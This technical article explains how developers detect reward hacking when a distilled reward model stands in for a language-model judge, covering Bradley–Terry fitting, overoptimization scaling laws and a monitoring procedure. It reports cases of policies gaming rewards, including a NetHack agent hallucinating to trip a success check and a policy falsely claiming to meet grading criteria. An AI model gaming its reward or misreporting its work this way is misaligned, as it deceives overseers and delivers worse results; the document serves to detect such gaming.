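# Re-querying the original language-model judge to detect reward hacking of a distilled reward model

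## How a language model's judgments become a reward

Re-querying the original judge is a check that AI developers can run on a distilled reward model during reinforcement learning. To build such a model, developers have a large language model compare or score sample outputs, then train a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce those judgments. The smaller model supplies the reward while another system trains, and that system can learn to produce outputs that the smaller model overrates. To detect this, developers send some of the system's current outputs back to the large model and check whether the two models' scores still agree.

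### The policy, the reward and the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by scoring its outputs. The policy receives an input and produces an output. For example, a chat model receives a prompt and writes a reply, and a game-playing agent receives a screen and chooses a move. A reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with high reward become more likely and outputs with low reward less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Because nobody has to supply a correct answer, the method suits tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to produce. But the policy learns whatever earns reward, so if the reward has errors, the policy can exploit them instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

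No rule can score a summary or a piece of advice the way the rules of chess score a game, so developers usually learn the reward from comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in three parts: people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores without moving too far from its starting point.

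Human comparisons are expensive, but a language model can make the comparisons instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 label pairs of outputs, and estimated that this cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Human raters then compared summaries from two policies, one trained on the AI labels and one on human labels, and preferred each equally often. The language model that supplies the labels is called the judge, and the model that learns to reproduce them is called the distilled reward model. Distillation is the general term for training one model on another's outputs.

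### From comparisons to a score

Developers first sample two outputs for a prompt, often from the policy before reinforcement learning begins, and ask the judge which is better. The judge's answer can depend on the order in which the outputs appear. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and the largest did so in 18%. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. The resulting label can be hard (A beats B) or soft (60% for A, 40% for B).

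A policy needs a number for each single output, and comparisons do not directly provide one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, fills the gap. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

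Training adjusts the reward model to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the judge will choose A 73% of the time. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the difference a little. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the difference, with a push nearly three times as strong. With a soft label of 60% for A, the loss is lowest when the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

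The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the same label equally well, so a distilled score has no natural zero and means little on its own. Hard labels also discard information, because a narrow win and a decisive one get the same label.

Once the reward model fits, developers usually freeze it and start reinforcement learning. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm updates the policy. Most developers subtract a penalty for the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The policy then maximises

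average of [r(output) − β × KL divergence]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the default that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used, a policy that has moved 20 nats gives up one point of reward. The judge takes no part in this stage. Lee and colleagues count that as an advantage: since the judge labels the examples only once, developers can afford a larger one.

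Three quantities describe each policy output. The distilled score comes from the reward model and is the only one the training algorithm receives. The judge score is the judge's assessment of the same output, and it exists only if someone queries the judge. The intended value is the output's worth under the intended objective, meaning what the designers want from the policy, and it cannot be measured directly. This arrangement is a double proxy, in which the distilled model stands in for the judge and the judge stands in for the intended objective. Either step can introduce an error. The distillation gap is the distilled score minus the judge score, once both are on a common scale, and the judge gap is the judge score minus the intended value.

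In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels agreed on 74.2%. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy was lost in distillation, because the two percentages come from different sets of examples and the judge's set contained only pairs on which human raters were confident. Human labels also differ from the intended value. Agreement between human annotators on this kind of data was earlier estimated at 73–77%.

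### Motif, a worked case from a game

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) applied the whole process to NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. The models are old, but the case is unusually well documented and includes an instance of reward hacking.

NetHack prints a short text message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from the play of existing agents and formed 500,000 pairs. The judge was Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which they prompted to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither. They then trained a small convolutional network to score single messages, using the Bradley–Terry loss with "neither" counted as half a win for each message. The network's only input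 was the message, read one character at a time.

Before handing these scores to the agent, Klissarov and colleagues set everything below the median to zero and divided the rest by the cube of a count of how often the message had appeared in the current episode. A count of three thus cut the reward to a twenty-seventh. Any comparison with Llama 2 would have to use the raw scores, from before these adjustments. The agent maximised a weighted sum:

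total reward = α₁ × distilled reward + α₂ × the game's own reward

For simplicity, Klissarov and colleagues did not update the reward model on the agent's later play and relied on what the model had learned from the original messages.

An agent trained only on the distilled reward, with α₂ set to zero, reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also behaved more like a human player. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because doing so earns points, while agents trained on the distilled reward did so in about a third of games.

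In the oracle task, the agent learned to earn the game's reward without reaching the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the combined reward (α₁ at 0.1 and α₂ at 10), the agent completed the task in about 30% of games but almost never went past the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stopped attacking and stayed near a monster until that monster happened to look like the Oracle, at which point the software marked the task complete.

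The agent exploited the game's own task reward, not the distilled reward. The task reward tested for success by checking what a nearby character looked like. The distilled reward contributed indirectly, by teaching the agent the survival skills it needed to reach the exploit. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour separately produce misaligned behaviour when combined. But when they reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the new agent instead learned to descend and look for the real Oracle.

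This case shows a limit of re-querying the judge. The exploit would have existed even if the small network had matched Llama 2 perfectly on every message, because the fault was in a success test that neither model had written.

Two smaller findings from the same work relate more closely to the double proxy. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, an error that even a perfect copy of the judge would inherit. And when Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by the message count, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama 2 had favoured messages about weapons and armour, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent kept seeking these objects even though this version of the task gave it no way to use them.

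### Why developers distil

The judge could instead score every output during training, but this would take much more computation than running the small network. Motif's agent ran at about 20,000 frames a second, and 10–20% of screens showed a message, so the judge would have 2,000 to 4,000 messages to score each second. At one call per message, without reusing scores for repeated messages, it would make 500,000 calls in two to four minutes, as many as the entire labelling job required. Each call also took more computation because Llama 2 wrote out an analysis.

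*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training runs on a language task that differed only in the source of reward. One used an 8-billion-parameter model that generated its verdicts as text. The other used a small scoring model, built on a 1.7-billion-parameter network and trained on 500 responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. By the point of comparison, the text-generating judge had used 89,912 seconds of computation and the small model 8,390, a ratio of 10.7. The saving in elapsed time was smaller, because judge calls run in parallel and the rest of training takes time too. The policy trained with the small model also scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594. However, the text-generating judge was not the model that had supplied the labels, so the comparison does not show how faithfully the small model reproduced GPT-4o's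 judgments.

The cost of judge calls can limit how much data a project uses. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a fact-checking policy whose reward required several judge calls for every question the policy asked. They cut a pool of about 17,000 claims to roughly 5,000 because training on the full pool would have cost too much.

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on an industrial recommendation system, gives a second motive. Its judge is a chain of evaluators that sorts each output into one of three grades: superior, average or bad. Three grades are too coarse a signal for reinforcement learning, and running the whole chain during training is too slow. The developers therefore copied the judge's trained network, replaced the part that produces text with one that produces a single number between 0 and 1, and trained the copy to rank outputs in the order of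 their grades. This distilled model is faster because it skips the multi-step evaluation.

### Distillation in 2026

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe distilling preferences from language models as standard practice. In their baseline, several open models answer each prompt, GPT-4o picks the better answer of each pair, and a 3-billion-parameter model learns from these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on a sample of 10,000 examples.

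Plain distillation made the judge much less accurate. On RewardBench, a test of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and its distilled copy 70.3%. On the hard portion of another test, RM-Bench, GPT-4o scored 48.2% and the copy 13.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the copy was consistently choosing the wrong answer on those pairs. Zhou and colleagues blame the training pairs. Two independently written answers differ in length, format and style as well as in quality, so a small model can fit many of the labels by learning those superficial features.

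Their remedy gets more information from the judge. The judge rewrites the rejected answer with as few edits as possible, so that the two versions differ mainly in what makes one better. It also scores both versions, and the small model learns the difference between the scores. If the judge gives 8 and 5, the target is a gap of 3, whereas a hard Bradley–Terry label would keep rewarding a wider gap. The small model also keeps training on text written by the judge, to preserve its general language ability. With these changes, the small model distilled from GPT-4o reached 79.5% on RewardBench and 32.2% on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which is better than before but still below the judge.

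Policies also improved. In one comparison, the length-corrected win rate against a reference model rose from 17.9% with the plain reward model to 20.1% with the improved one. GPT-4o graded this benchmark and was also the judge behind the reward, so the gain is good evidence that the policy moved closer to GPT-4o's preferences but weaker evidence that it better met the intended objective.

### Why the copy goes stale

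Those accuracy figures all measure a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy's answers. As the policy trains, its outputs move away from the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

Ackermann and colleagues give the argument a precise form. Call the starting policy π₁ and the policy after some number of updates πᵢ. The reward model's parameters, θ°, are the ones that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on outputs from π₁. Training at the later stage needs the parameters θ* that minimise it on outputs from πᵢ. By definition,

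loss of θ° on πᵢ ≥ loss of θ* on πᵢ

and in general the two sides are equal only at the start, when πᵢ and π₁ are the same. Labelling more outputs from π₁ does not close the difference, because θ° already stands for the best fit with unlimited data. The argument depends on the reward model being too limited to represent the labeller exactly. If it could, one set of parameters would be right everywhere. A 3-billion-parameter copy of a far larger judge has to compromise somewhere, and it makes its compromises on the outputs it never saw.

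Ackermann and colleagues isolated this process in a toy experiment. They defined a bumpy reward over a two-dimensional action space and fitted a reward model with only four hidden units to samples from the starting policy. The model ranked those samples well, but its accuracy on the policy's current actions fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

A similar pattern appeared when language models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The judge preferred the summaries of a policy trained against a fixed reward model to the reference summaries 57.0% of the time. That win rate rose to 70.4%, with no new labels, when the reward model was periodically refitted with more weight on old labels for outputs the current policy was likely to produce. Correcting the reward model's staleness does not explain all of the improvement,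 because the method also measured the KL penalty from a more recent version of the policy. In a related test with a different labeller, the KL change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the refitted reward model raised it to 71.7%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The KL penalty slows the drift by keeping the policy close to the kind of outputs the reward model was trained on, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs, or having the judge score them directly, avoids the problem but brings back the judge queries that distillation was meant to save. A developer who does neither can't detect overoptimization from the training curve, because the distilled score keeps rising after the quality of the outputs has levelled off or begun to fall.

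## What makes a signal gold

To notice that quality has stopped improving, a developer needs a second measurement of the same outputs that is accurate enough to check the distilled score against. Researchers call this second measurement a gold signal. A measurement is gold when people use it to check one that is easier to obtain, so the gold signal in one comparison can be the measurement being tested in another.

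Medical researchers use "gold standard" in a loose sense and a strict one. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, define it as the best test available under reasonable conditions. For example, they say micro computed tomography, a very detailed X-ray scan, can be the gold standard for finding decay between the back teeth because microscopic examination of the enamel has confirmed its accuracy. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve the term for a test that finds every case and raises no false alarms. They call anything less an imperfect reference standard, and warn that judging a new test against one biases the comparison. For instance, if the new test is right and the reference is wrong, the disagreement counts against the new test.

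In machine learning, ground truth usually means the correct answer itself, such as the result of a chess game. A summary has no correct answer to check against, so a gold signal has to stand in for its intended value.

A gold signal can score outputs that did not exist when training began. A held-out test set, which is a fixed collection of labelled examples kept out of training, covers only outputs collected beforehand, even if the gold signal supplied the labels. Accuracy on it can therefore mislead once the policy has changed, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

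*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. RewardBench, one such benchmark, can rank reward models but gives no information about a particular policy halfway through training.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) brought the gold signal into the systematic study of reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far a policy can push a reward model before quality falls. Using human labellers would have been very expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

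A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy was in effect a distilled reward model, with the gold model as the judge. Policies could then exploit the proxy, while the gold model scored their outputs without influencing them.

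Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n optimises harder against the proxy. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

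Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts rose and then fell smoothly. Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the initial policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α mostly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β mostly determines how strongly the losses build up. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

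These formulas came from trying different curve shapes on the data, so it matters whether they predict new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves predict the gold score much better than the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

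### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n formula multiplies out to αd − βd². At the peak its slope is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β) and R = α² / (4β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence. The curve is a parabola, so the score falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = 5, or 25 nats.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula gives 6.25 nats at about n = 1,400 and 10 nats at n = 60,000, where the gold score in the example has fallen only to 1.16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is very improbable and n is not too large, but it can be far too high when there are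 few possible answers. For example, if a policy chooses between two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = β e^(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. It then falls more slowly than for best-of-n. The gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or 7.4 times as many nats, compared with four times as many for best-of-n. The formula cannot hold at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

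Coefficients do not carry over between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The values from the best-of-n example, α = 1 and β = 0.2, would put the peak gold score for reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of almost 3,000 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also add to the KL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

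### Selection on noise

Some shortfall is unavoidable whenever anyone picks outputs by an imperfect score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus an independent random error Z. The outputs with the highest proxy scores will tend to be good ones, but they will also tend to be ones with lucky errors. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of an output with proxy score s is

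E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the gold score X and the noise Z both average zero, with Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25. The fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) is then 0.8, so an output with a proxy score of 1 has an expected gold score of 0.8, and an output with a proxy score of 5 has an expected gold score of 4. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1 while the expected gold score rises. Because variances are positive, the fraction is above zero, and a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Noise of this kind can therefore waste part of the optimisation but can't make the expected gold score fall, and a widening gap is not by itself evidence that quality is getting worse.

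The gold scores in the experiment did fall, so at least one assumption must have failed. The errors may have been heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent and heavy-tailed, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the true value back down to its starting average, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors. But scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which makes this a less likely explanation for ordinary reward models.

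Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyzed two cases without it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then still rises with the proxy, even if goal and error are correlated. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors occur mainly on low-value outputs, so raising the proxy score drives the goal towards its minimum. The second case is much closer to reward hacking, where the policy finds bad outputs that the reward model greatly overrates.

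Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They think β mostly reflects this failure, while noise reduces α, the early gain, but they did not test that division directly.

Suppose developers retrain the proxy on fresh labels for new outputs, so that the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stages. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a final gold score βd log k higher than without retraining. In this calculation, retraining recovers some of the loss from unfamiliar outputs but none of the loss from noise.

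### KL penalties, proxy size and data

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. It raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty also made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. The team switched it off for their other runs, and cautioned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

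Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the arrangement with a different 7-billion-parameter model as the gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single proxy, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but considerably reduced performance. When they trained five proxies and combined the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest as the reward, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not correct the proxy, which would explain the difference.

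Larger proxies changed the curve. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest fall in β moves the peak much further out. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from a divergence of 20 nats to 106. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

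More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons substantially improved the gold score, while four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. α and β followed no clear pattern as the amount of data grew, so the experiment did not settle how much a given number of labels can improve a policy.

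### The 2026 law for data

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, gave an answer. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the average gold score can rise by no more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold scores across possible answers, p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt, and min means the smaller of the two quantities.

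The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats from a starting point chosen without knowledge of the scores can gain at most σ√(2K), which explains the square-root rise at the beginning of Gao and colleagues' curves. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can at best choose the highest-scoring of the suitable ones. The expected maximum of N normally distributed scores grows only like the square root of log N.

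Raising the KL budget past roughly K = log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Extra labels also bring sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger proxies.

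The law lets developers relate the KL budget to the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues could not do. Its exact numbers are less useful for reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. The theory also does not explain why the gold score falls after its peak. It gives an upper bound, and its proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. On average, such a proxy does not overrate the answers a policy selects with it, so harder optimisation would never lower the expected gold score. A trained network is a worse estimate, and its errors cause the fall.

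### Truth by stipulation

According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), comparing average proxy and gold scores has become the standard way to study overoptimization, but averages miss discrepancies among the highest-scoring outputs. In these experiments, the researchers stipulate that the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues defined the 6-billion-parameter model's output as the ground truth, which made the model gold in the strict medical sense by definition and every disagreement the proxy's error.

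When a developer sends fresh outputs back to a language-model judge, the judge serves as a gold signal only in the loose sense. It is the best reference available at the price, but it still approximates the intended objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) classes language-model judges as proxy rewards, alongside trained reward models. The gold curves therefore carry over to the distillation gap, the error they measured, but not to the judge gap, which the experiment set to zero. Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that the labels may differ from what people actually want and that their setup cannot detect this difference.

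Their riddle shows such a difference. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the proxy picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge".

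## Measuring divergence by asking the judge again

A developer can use the judge as a gold signal during training by asking it to score outputs that the current policy has just produced. The distilled reward model scores the same outputs, and the developer tracks how far the two sets of scores diverge.

### The procedure

The first two steps below happen before training and the rest at every checkpoint.

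1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and keep it out of training. Fix the judge's version, prompt and settings.
2. Sample outputs from the starting policy on these prompts and score them with both models. Record the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores.
3. At regular intervals, such as every 20 training steps, sample new outputs from the current policy on the same prompts.
4. Score every output with both models. Use the raw distilled score, before the KL penalty or any other adjustment.
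5. Put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's step-0 mean and dividing by its step-0 standard deviation. Call the results D for the distilled model and J for the judge.
6. Record the average of D, the average of J, and the distillation gap:

   G(t) = average of (D − J) over the outputs sampled at step t

7. Compare the gap with its starting value, which is zero on this scale.

A distilled score has no natural zero, so without step 5 the subtraction would mean little. Gao and colleagues likewise shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The constants have to stay at their step 0 values, because recomputing the means at each checkpoint would make both averages zero every time, and so the gap too.

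If the judge can only compare outputs, the developer can have it compare each new output with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the distilled model's scores for the two answers into a predicted probability that the new output wins, and the judge's choices give the actual win rate. If the distilled model predicts that the policy will win 80% of comparisons but the judge prefers the policy's output in 65%, the gap is 15 percentage points. The two rates need no rescaling, although the gap may not start at zero.

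The outputs have to come from the current policy because training can make a rare error common. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. The language-model judge rewarded complete documentation and overrated notes with invented vital signs. In the starting model's output, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented details. The team showed another model eight labelled notes from the starting model and had it revise the judge's instructions. Training against the revised judge raised the share to 19.8%. A random sample of eight notes has a 12% chance of including at least one such note if it comes from the starting model, and an 83% chance if it comes from the trained model.

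That experiment had no distilled copy, but the same arithmetic applies to one. If the copy overrates one type of output by 2 points, this adds 0.06 points to the mean gap when that type makes up 3% of outputs and 1 point when it makes up half. The check therefore tends to find such an error only after training has begun to make the overrated outputs more common.

### Four measures of disagreement

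The mean gap can miss serious disagreement, because overrated and underrated outputs cancel out. Developers can calculate three other measures from the same scores:

- **Share of pairs ranked oppositely.** Take two outputs for the same prompt and count the pair if the distilled model scores one higher and the judge the other.
- **Rank correlation.** Sort the outputs by each model's score and correlate their positions. The result runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.
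- **Share approved only by the distilled model.** Set a pass mark and count the outputs that pass with the distilled model but fail with the judge.

The table shows all four applied to two invented cases. Each case has three answers to one prompt, scored between 0 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.6.

| Measure | Distilled 0.7, 0.8, 0.9; judge 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | Distilled 0.9, 0.5, 0.1; judge 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
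|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked oppositely | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Approved only by the distilled model | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both ranking measures miss uniform overrating. They can also get worse without any reward hacking, because when a policy's answers to a prompt become equally good, small random errors decide their order. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation equals 1 minus twice the share of opposite pairs, so it adds nothing to that share. The approval measure misses any change that does not cross the pass mark, such as a fall in the judge's score from 0.5 to 0.1 when the pass mark is 0.6.

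The ranking measures most closely reflect what the policy is currently learning. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward in a group therefore leaves the update unchanged, but reversing the order of two answers pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The mean gap better reflects how earlier training has changed the outputs.

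### Why the trend matters more than the level

A gap that stays constant usually reflects a difference in strictness between the two scorers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example from a run in which an answer key supplied the true correctness of all 25,600 sampled answers. The average reward minus the average correctness stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 training steps. The reward was slightly too strict, and the policy did not exploit it.

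*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A good proxy's scores correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than a threshold such as the base policy's own level. A developer applying this to the judge would check whether the correlation has weakened since step 0 and whether the judge score has dropped below its starting value. The second test is lenient, because a policy can improve a great deal, lose most of the gain and still pass. Comparing the judge score with its highest value so far gives an earlier warning.

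A growing gap does not prove exploitation either, since noise alone can widen it. On the step-0 scale, a developer can estimate how much widening to expect from noise. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores at step 0, and D̄ is the average distilled score now, then

expected judge score = ρ × D̄

expected gap = (1 − ρ) × D̄

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the distilled score has risen by 2 standard deviations. If noise is the only cause of divergence, the judge score should rise by 1.6 standard deviations, leaving a gap of 0.4. A rise of 1.5 would be consistent with noise, but a rise of only 0.5 would leave a gap of 1.5, far more than expected from noise. This estimate is rough because it assumes normally distributed scores and ignores differences between prompts. The clearest sign of exploitation is a judge score that falls while the distilled score rises, which noise of this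 kind can't produce.

### Saturated scores and changed judges

If the judge marks out of 10, its score levels off once most outputs earn the top mark. The distilled score can keep rising because a Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, and the resulting gap looks like exploitation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the score could not separate them.

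*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this loss of resolution with a tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards. For example, if six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are ties, a rate of 53.6%. If the judge's tie rate has risen and its scores are near the maximum, a flat judge curve is weak evidence. Having the judge compare pairs directly may restore some of the detail.

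The judge can also change during a run, especially if an outside company hosts it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 score the same set of proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them an identical score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A version change like that during training would make the gap jump even if the policy had stopped learning.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting changes in the judge with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with human labels. The current judge regularly rescores some of these anchors. Since the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. A developer needs only the judge's scores from step 0 to notice a change, but the human labels help show which version of the judge is more accurate.

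Changing the judge's prompt can matter as much. The policy in *OPD Before RL* increasingly claimed to have satisfied the marking criteria even when its answers lacked the required derivation, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the researchers regraded the answers with a prompt that warned about shortcuts and required quoted evidence, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new prompt may well be better, but the distilled model never learned to reproduce its verdicts. A developer who wants to use both prompts should run both from step 0 and plot their scores separately.

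### The original judge or a stronger one

A more capable judge seems like a better reference, but it answers a different question. For any output, with all scores on a common scale,

distilled − stronger judge = (distilled − original judge) + (original judge − stronger judge)

Querying the original judge isolates the distillation gap, which is the difference between the distilled model's scores and the original judge's. Querying a stronger judge mixes in the original judge's own errors. If that comparison shows a problem, the developer can't tell whether retraining the distilled model on more of the original judge's labels would help, because those labels would repeat the judge's mistakes. The distillation gap and the judge's errors can also cancel each other out. But a stronger judge may catch an exploit that fools both the original judge and the distilled model, which the original judge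 can't do. Scoring a sample with both judges measures the distillation gap and the original judge's errors separately.

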